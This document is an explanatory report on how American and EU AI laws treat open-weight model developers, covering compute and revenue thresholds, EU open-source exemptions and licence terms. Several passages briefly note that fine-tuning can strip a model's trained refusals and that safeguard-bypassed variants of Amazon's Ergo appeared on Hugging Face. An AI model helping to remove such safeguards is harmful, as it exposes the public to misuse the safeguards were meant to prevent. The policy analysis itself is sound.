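# How AI laws treat open-weight models, and whether they unfairly target open-source developers

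## Open-weight models and the legal duties their developers can face

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers can use it only through an app or a programming interface (API). Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and the US Congress have written or proposed rules for developers of the most capable models. Critics say these rules unfairly target open-source developers, a complaint also made during the 2024 debate over California's Senate Bill 1047.

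The complaint that AI laws unfairly target open-source developers rests on a real difference. A company that runs its model as a service can switch the service off, but a developer who has published a model's weights cannot shut down the copies other people have downloaded. The same rule may therefore be easy for the company to follow and impossible for the developer. Supporters of regulation argue that because a release cannot be undone, developers should take care before it. How far either argument applies to a particular law depends on what the law requires, of whom and when.

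### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are the billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts them until the model's output fits the patterns in its training data. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) treat weights as the component that matters most for governance. An outsider who has only the weights can put the finished model to new uses, even without the training data and code needed to rebuild it from scratch.

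Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few people can run the largest ones at home. Webster and Xu's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes. The smallest official version of Ergo, a model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type, according to *Amazon Ergo* (2026) on the German site KIberblick. Users without such hardware have to rent it or wait for smaller models to improve. That wait may be short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the most capable models from a year or less before.

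Anyone with the model's files and the necessary hardware can run it without connecting to the developer, who then doesn't see the questions or answers. They can also share copies of the files or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, usually with far less computing power than the original training took. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to adapt it to its own records. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer trained in, and Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of doing so as minimal. Some people weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally while fine-tuning it for something harmless. One day after Ergo's release, KIberblick found that variants with the safeguards deliberately bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model files.

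The developer of a closed model can respond to abuse by reading its logs, suspending a customer, patching the model for every user at once or withdrawing it. None of these measures works on a copy that someone has already downloaded. A developer who discovers a flaw after publishing a model can post a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and taking down the original page does not remove existing copies. The only remaining tool is the licence, the legal terms that come with the files, which the developer can enforce only against people it can find and sue. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted the models anyway.

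Developers can't recall other people's copies of a model once they publish its weights, and many choose the publication date with some care. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. It could have withdrawn the model during those twelve days. It had also removed cybersecurity data from the training material, which didn't depend on keeping control of the model. According to Moonshot's figures, reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released model solves 81% of the problems on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Moonshot still has the same powers as any closed developer over its own hosted service, but not over other people's copies.

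### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

People often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably, and companies have reasons to encourage that. A model is open-weight if its developer has published its weights. Whether it is open-source depends on what the licence lets other people do and, under stricter definitions, on how much else the developer has disclosed.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released V4-Pro and V4-Flash in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, share or sell the models as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. The Chinese company Z.ai lists the same licence on its model card for *GLM-5.3-Flash*, so all three models are open source if judged by their licences.

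Ergo is open-weight but not open-source. Amazon's own licence for it permits commercial use, fine-tuning, redistribution and sale, but with conditions that no ordinary open-source licence contains. A company that sells access to Ergo as a hosted service needs a separate contract with Amazon once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. KIberblick points out that the limit counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, whatever share comes from Ergo, so a large firm needs the contract even if its hosting business is small. An acceptable use policy applies to everybody and forbids deliberately getting round the model's safeguards, so the people who posted the altered copies on Hugging Face broke the licence.

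Moonshot put much the same $20 million clause into the licences for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro because, once weights are public, almost any cloud company can sell access to them and undercut the developer. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports, for example, that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) for its V4-Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. Webster and Xu call Moonshot's threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A company or researcher using Kimi K3 internally still pays nothing. Webster and Xu add that hosts that once needed only the files now need a contract with Moonshot, which creates a commercial relationship that a government can regulate or forbid.

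A permissive licence is not enough to meet every definition of open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has long maintained the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. DeepSeek V4 would probably not meet this definition. Its technical paper gives the amount of training text, 32 to 33 trillion tokens, but names no datasets, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

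Governments have not agreed on a definition either. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that under Singapore's governance framework, an open-source developer is expected to supply everything needed to retrain the model from scratch, while a US transparency bill mentioned a possible exemption for open-source models without defining them. Developers use the term more loosely and have applied it to models whose licences restrict commercial use. The definition matters wherever a law treats open-source models more lightly. The EU AI Act does so on conditions that include the licence, so a developer can publish its weights, call the model open-source and still fail to qualify.

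### Who publishes strong open-weight models

The best open-weight models in late 2026 come from companies, most of them Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax are other prominent Chinese developers. Amazon's Ergo is the strongest from the United States. Amazon (2026) also compares Ergo with open-weight models from the French company Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia.

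Their motives are mostly commercial. Amazon sells cloud computing and its own chips, and a free model creates demand for both. Webster and Xu write that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company released later ones with open weights. In a game-theoretic model by Qiu and colleagues, a developer gains reputation and outside improvements from openness but loses subscription revenue, so the better its AI model is at the start, the more the developer tends to prefer keeping it closed. The analysis is simplified, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very capable model, was still released with open weights.

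The gap between these models and closed ones depends on how it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses each open-weight model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer.

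Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months from January to May 2026. For cyber capabilities alone, it found a lag of six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

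Public tests probably overstate the ability of open-weight models. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 in Amazon's runs, ahead of every closed model in the table, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own business and kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon has an interest in that private test, where Ergo ranks first among the open-weight models, but Ergo still trails Opus 5.5 by 20 points. Three to seven months is a fair estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability, though the lag can be longer on hard, unfamiliar work.

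The phrase "open-source developer" therefore covers people in very different positions. A few well-funded companies train models near the frontier, while far more people publish smaller models or adapt the ones those companies release. Özcan and colleagues found that Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, and that even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times the size of others. A law written for the maker of Kimi or Ergo may never apply to a student who fine-tunes a small model, so anyone who claims that a law targets open source should say which group they mean.

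### Duty, penalty and liability

Arguments about these laws often use "liable" for any legal trouble a developer might face. At least three separate things hide under the word.

A regulatory duty is something a law requires of a developer whether or not anyone is harmed. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model (a general model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations) on or before the day they deploy it.

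A public penalty is money the state can collect when a developer breaks a legal duty. If a large developer deploys such a model without publishing a report, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can bring the case even if no one was harmed, and any money collected does not go to victims. The term in American statutes is "civil penalty", which is easy to confuse with civil liability.

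Civil liability is an obligation to pay for harm that has occurred, usually after a lawsuit. Suppose a criminal downloads a model and uses it to write malware that shuts down a clinic's computers. The clinic might sue the developer for negligence, arguing that a developer taking reasonable care, the care a sensible person would take in the same situation, would have tested for this ability or held the weights back. The clinic would also have to show that the lack of care caused its loss. Any damages would go to the clinic. Such a suit needs no AI statute, because negligence law is older than all of these bills, and the veto of SB 1047 left it in place.

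A developer can face a penalty even if its model hurt nobody, and it can be sued even if it filed every required document on time. Open release makes little difference to duties that apply before publication, because the developer still controls the model while it runs the tests and writes the report. It matters much more when a duty continues after release, or when a court has to decide who is liable for damage done with a copy that a stranger altered. Whether paperwork will crush small developers depends on which companies a law's duties cover and what those companies must file. The worry that developers will be held liable for strangers' crimes is a separate question, which depends on the rules on fault and causation.

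### The main laws and bills

These are the measures at the centre of the dispute, with their status in early December 2026:

- California SB 1047: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and it never became law.
- California SB 53: Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act: Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
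- Illinois SB 315: a measure on frontier AI from the 2025–26 session of the state's General Assembly.
- The EU AI Act: in force since August 2024, with duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025 and fines available against them since August 2026.
- The US federal proposals of 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, none of which Congress has passed.

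## Which models a law covers: compute, cost and revenue thresholds

Most of these measures use training compute to decide which developers they cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). American measures mostly use a threshold of 10^26 operations, while the EU uses lower thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25. Several American measures add a financial threshold, which in most of them determines how many duties a developer has.

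| Measure | Training compute | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Computing must also be worth over $100 million |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | None for basic duties; over $500 million in annual revenue for heavier ones |
| RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above a revenue line, as in SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | More than 10^26 | None for basic duties; over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending for the second tier, more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion for the third |
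| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23, as a guide | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None |

### The American thresholds

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing was worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Salaries and data did not count toward the $100 million. Because the bill used market prices, a company could not avoid coverage by using its own chips or getting a large discount. The developer estimated the cost itself, but the estimate had to be reasonable. The bill set separate, lower thresholds for fine-tuned models.

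SB 53 has no cost test. Under its definitions, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the developer applies. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model if it intends to use that much compute.

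Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model, and a large one must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The revenue can come from any business, so Amazon would be a large frontier developer as soon as it trained a model above the compute threshold, even if it gave the model away.

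New York and Illinois follow the same pattern, and New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same $500 million figure. A Utah bill that died in the state senate this year also used that figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. Any entity that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever its income. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. To be a very large frontier developer, it must meet both of the higher thresholds, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending.

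These sums cover the preceding 36 months, so they are not directly comparable with California's annual figure. Revenue of $50 million over three years is about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of SB 53's threshold. The spending condition is the main barrier keeping smaller companies out of the second tier. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies.

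Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. The text of the revised bill had still not been published a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), so the tier figures given here are from July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revision as the least prescriptive of three serious federal proposals and reports that the other original sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is not formally attached to it.

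The AI Kill Switch Act, another federal bill, uses cost and revenue thresholds instead of an operation count, according to Broadband Breakfast. It applies if the computing used to train a system cost over $100 million and an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away and lets other firms sell access could have one of the most widely used models in the world and never reach the revenue threshold.

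### The EU's two lines

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. As a guide, it counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both criteria can still be exempt from the rules if it does just one narrow thing, and a model trained with less compute can be covered if it is general enough.

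The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and so classifies it as having systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In that notification, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties for systemic-risk models end, and if it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

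These EU rules apply regardless of the provider's revenue or home country. The European Commission counts offering a model for download as placing it on the EU market, so a Chinese company that publishes weights for Europeans to use is also a provider. For models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate its compute with a short formula:

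compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula is a good approximation, but it leaves out some smaller computations, such as relating distant parts of a long text to each other.

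Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's figure. That is nearly four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

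Most large open-weight models since then use a different design, called mixture of experts. Part of such a model is split into many sub-networks, the "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The formula should therefore count only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its compute was about 3.3 × 10^24. Using the total parameter count would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU's line.

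The same mistake produces an even larger error for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the company's flagship from April 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and its initial training used about 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.2 × 10^26 with all the parameters, which is above every threshold in the table, but 9.7 × 10^24 with only the active ones, which is about 3% below the EU's systemic-risk line.

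Even so, V4-Pro probably exceeds that threshold, because the estimate covers only the initial training. A recital of the AI Act says the count also includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Another 3 × 10^23 operations, the equivalent of training V4-Pro on one trillion more tokens, would put it over the threshold. Outsiders can only estimate the total, which DeepSeek can calculate.

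| Model | Estimated compute | EU general-purpose (10^23) | EU systemic risk (10^25) | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, FRONTIER (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 2 | About 3 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 plus later training | Yes | Borderline | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |

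The table covers only compute. The figure for Grok 2, whose weights Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025, is Epoch AI's estimate. It is less certain than the others because xAI did not disclose the inputs needed to calculate it. The figure for Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, is calculated from the model's 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens.

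Newer models are harder to place relative to these thresholds. The size of Kimi K3's weights, 1.56 terabytes, gives a rough idea of its total parameters but not of how many are active, which is the number the formula uses. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in initial training, a developer using 50 trillion tokens would need a model with about 333 billion active parameters, ten times as many as Kimi K2 has. Heavy use of reinforcement learning could close some of that gap, because the model generates many attempts at each task. The published number of training tokens does not include those operations. Scoring close to closed models does not establish that Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo is a frontier model in the legal sense.

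### Hard cases

Developers can make a small model much stronger by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Training the small model takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, and generating the text takes about 8.1 × 10^23. Together, these are less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one.

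When a company trains a small model on text from a large one, the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total. SB 53 counts the original training run plus the changes a developer makes to a "preceding foundation model", so it would include the large model's training if the company had cut down the large model itself. The EU could still designate a distilled model that turned out to be dangerous, but neither SB 53 nor the July FRONTIER Act lets a regulator add a model below the compute threshold.

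Cheaper computing would have taken some models out of SB 1047's scope, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, the training would cost $139 million, and SB 1047 would have covered the model. At $1 an hour, it would cost $69 million, and the same model would not have been covered. Under SB 53, the price doesn't affect whether that model is covered, but a pure compute test takes in more models as prices fall, because more developers can afford to cross the line.

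SB 1047's cost test would have protected a small start-up spending its own money, but it offered less protection to a non-profit using donated computing. For example, a research institute with $10 million a year in donations might receive a grant of chip time worth $300 million and use it to train an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Because SB 1047 valued computing at market prices, whoever paid, and included non-governmental organisations in its definition of a developer, the institute would have had the same duties as a technology giant.

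SB 53 would be less demanding for the institute, which would have only the basic duties because its revenue is below $500 million even if the grant counts as income. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't define gross revenue, so it is unclear whether the grant would count, but the institute would stay in the lowest tier either way because it has not spent $1 billion. The EU's systemic-risk threshold doesn't depend on revenue or spending, and the model would be well above it.

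Revenue tests have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a company that has plenty of investors but no customers. Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt at a federal law was a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the draft's revenue-only thresholds would have let a rich laboratory train frontier models without any obligations under the law. The post calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

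The post says that the FRONTIER Act fixed the problem by removing the revenue floor from the lowest tier, but that fixed it only for the basic duties. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and earned nothing would still be in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. Anthropic has proposed a test without this gap. It would cover a developer of very large models if it has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

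A foreign laboratory with modest sales would have different duties under almost every measure. Suppose a Chinese company earns $300 million a year, has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years and publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have only the basic duties in California, but it would be a large developer under the July FRONTIER Act and would have the full systemic-risk duties in the EU. SB 1047 would have covered it in full if compute were priced at $2 a chip-hour. The thresholds don't settle whether an American state could collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

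### Is compute a good measure?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know early how much compute they will use. SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a model, to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. SB 53 likewise identifies frontier developers by the compute they intend to use. A law based on test results could not apply before training, because there would be no model to test. It would also require agreement on which tests to run and how hard testers should try to get dangerous answers out of a model.

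A compute threshold also exempts small developers without the law having to define "small". At the prices used above, 10^26 operations cost between $69 million and $139 million, before salaries and failed experiments. No student or hobbyist trains a model on that scale with their own money. This is strong evidence against the complaint that the American laws would overwhelm ordinary open-source developers with paperwork, at least for those who train their own models. The evidence is weaker for the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which cost about $140,000 at $2 an hour. A small company or university group can afford that, though the duties at that level are much lighter.

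The best argument against compute thresholds is that compute measures the resources used to train a model rather than its abilities. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. Yet the EU presumes systemic risk for the Llama model but not for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI also found that models that run on consumer graphics cards catch up with the best models within about a year. If a model trained with 10^26 operations has a dangerous ability today, a model far below the threshold may have it before long.

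Training compute is also hard to check from outside, as with V4-Pro, and it doesn't reflect improvements made after training. For example, a user can often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, which doesn't add to the compute that the law counts.

Compute is still useful as a first filter, but these objections are reasons to look at the model itself afterwards. The EU does this by letting developers contest the presumption and by keeping the power to designate smaller models. The American state laws are simpler and more predictable, but they cover a developer just above the threshold even if it can show that its model is harmless, and they place no duties on one just below it, however capable its model is. This has mostly suited open-weight developers so far, because efficient designs have kept well-known models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 far below 10^26 operations.

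### Who can change the thresholds

Fixed thresholds become outdated, so it matters who can change them. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set a new compute threshold by January 2027 and updated it every year, with the power to raise or lower it. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have had to approve each change. Open-source developers had some reason to worry that the agency could lower the threshold, but it could not have changed the $100 million cost test, which the California Legislature wrote into the bill and tied to inflation. The bill would not have covered a newly trained model that cost less than that, however low the compute threshold went.

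Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The New York and Illinois legislatures can likewise amend the figures in their own laws. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace its 10^26 threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

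The European Commission must raise or lower the 10^25 threshold when technological developments make it necessary. The 10^23 figure is easier to change because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means.

The July FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary in the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also reflects this limit. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

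That would reassure a developer who fears that a regulator will gradually extend the law to smaller models. But it fits badly with another part of the same section, which requires the under secretary to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. As algorithms become more efficient, a given ability needs less compute. That is a reason to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do.

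## Exemptions for open-source models in European Union law

The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations covers small companies and university groups that no American frontier law covers. The AI Act reduces the burden with exemptions for open source, and Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists four of them, in Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6). People who release weights rely mainly on Articles 53(2) and 54(6), which deal with general-purpose models. Article 25(4) exempts publishers of open-source tools from the written agreements that other suppliers must sign with makers of high-risk AI, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

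Article 2(12) deals with AI systems, meaning finished applications such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them. It exempts systems under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or covered by the transparency rules in Article 50 (text as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). An open-source program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so it is not exempt, and an open-source chatbot must still tell people that they are talking to a machine. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". It covers an open-source spellchecker, for example, but a spellchecker would have almost no duties under the Act anyway.

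### Six questions for a developer

A developer who plans to publish weights can work out its position under the Act by asking six questions in order:

1. Is it a general-purpose model?
2. Will it be on the EU market?
3. Is the licence free and open-source?
4. Are the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model public?
5. Is the model free of charge and not monetised in some other way?
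6. Does it pose systemic risk?

The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not apply if the answer to either of the first two questions is no. The developer gets the exemption if the answers to the first five are all yes and the answer to the last is no.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is too narrow to count as general-purpose. The legal definition also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission changed its compute guideline after a public consultation because its original examples included several small models that academics and non-profits had trained purely for research.

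A model is on the EU market once somebody supplies it there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives away weights to attract cloud customers is acting commercially. A hobbyist who shares a model for fun may not be, though the Commission would decide such cases individually. If a developer uploads a model to Hugging Face, the provider is the developer rather than Hugging Face. If a loose collaboration builds a model, the provider is usually the collaboration's coordinator.

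Developers outside Europe can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another firm builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe anyway, that firm becomes the provider. A release that excludes the EU would fail the licence test, because the Commission does not accept access rules that discriminate by country of origin, but its developer would not need the exemption.

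### Licences that qualify

Under Article 53(2), a model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. Recital 102, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, allows the licence to require that people credit the original developer and share their versions on the same or similar terms. The MIT licence that DeepSeek and Z.ai use easily qualifies.

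A research-only licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption. If a university spin-off trains a model with 5 × 10^23 operations and, worried about misuse, permits only non-commercial research, it must write the technical documentation that it could have skipped under the MIT licence. Requiring more paperwork for the more cautious licence is an awkward result for a safety law, although a group with no commercial activity at all might already have been outside the rules.

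The European Commission also lists extra licensing above a user threshold among the terms that disqualify a licence. Meta's Llama licences fail for this reason, even though the threshold affects only a handful of companies. They require a company to ask for permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is a closer case. It requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. This licence would probably qualify, because displaying the name is a form of credit and not a limit on use.

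The $20 million clauses in the licences for Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would disqualify both models from the exemption, because the guidelines reject any requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses. The strongest American and Chinese open-weight models therefore lose the exemption, whatever their training compute.

Safety conditions are harder to judge. The guidelines first say a licence should allow use without restrictions other than credit and sharing terms, but later accept terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on using a model to design nerve agents should be allowed. Ergo's ban on deliberately getting round safeguards is less certain to be allowed, because it limits how people may modify the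 model, and the Commission describes modification as a right without "other restrictions". A developer may also verify users' identities before a download if the checks are reasonable and don't discriminate unfairly.

Under the fourth question, the developer must publish the weights and describe the architecture, what kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and cannot do, and what people need to build it into a product. The developer does not have to publish the training code or data, so DeepSeek V4 can meet this condition even though it would probably fail the Open Source Initiative's definition.

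### Making money from a free model

Many companies publish weights and also sell access to the same model on their own servers. Under the European Commission's reading, they keep the exemption if the paid service is optional and the weights remain free to download and use. DeepSeek's paid API does not disqualify it, and neither would a premium version with extra tools. A company loses the exemption if people can use the model only on the company's own website and that site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. It also loses the exemption if it requires users to buy a support contract, or if it lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses.

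The Commission treats requiring personal data for access to a model like charging for it, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. For example, a download page that requires an email address and passes it to the sales team would count as monetisation. Sales between microenterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than ten staff, do not.

The law is stricter about paid services than the guidelines are. Recital 103 denies the exemption to components "otherwise monetised, including through the provision of technical support or other services". Read literally, that wording could include optional paid hosting. The Commission's narrower reading makes more sense, since few companies could afford to train a large model and earn nothing from it. But a company that combines free weights with paid hosting is relying on an interpretation that the EU's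 Court of Justice could reject.

### What the exemption removes

| Duty | Other general-purpose models | Exempt open-source models | Systemic-risk models, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
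| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, security | No | No | Yes |

Article 53(2) removes both documentation duties. Without this exemption, the provider would have to keep an up-to-date technical file on the model's design, training, test results, computing resources and energy use, and hand it over on request. Article 54(6) removes the requirement to appoint a representative in the EU, which matters most to American and Chinese developers.

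The copyright policy has to explain how the developer respects EU copyright law, including requests by rights holders to keep their work out of text and data mining. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the public summary must describe public and private datasets, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data. Recital 104 explains that both duties remain because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what went into it or whether its developer followed copyright law. For example, a novelist cannot tell from DeepSeek V4's published weights whether DeepSeek used a particular book.

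Providers need not retrain models released before 2 August 2025, or make them unlearn anything, if doing so is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify the gaps. The exemption does not affect claims for damage, which fall under other laws, including the EU's Product Liability Directive.

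### Why it ends at systemic risk

Openness can replace some documentation, because people who have the weights and a good description can examine the model themselves. But it does not make a dangerous ability less dangerous, so under Recital 104, transparency and an open-source licence are not a sufficient reason to excuse a systemic-risk model from its duties. The Act also treats how a developer releases a model and whether its safeguards can be removed as factors that may influence systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, and both factors count against open-weight models.

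If the computing DeepSeek used after V4-Pro's initial training took it over 10^25 operations, the MIT licence would no longer spare it anything. DeepSeek would have to notify the Commission, prepare both sets of documents and appoint a representative, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk. It would also have the four duties in Article 55, which the European Commission sets out as follows:

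- evaluate the model with standard methods and current tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

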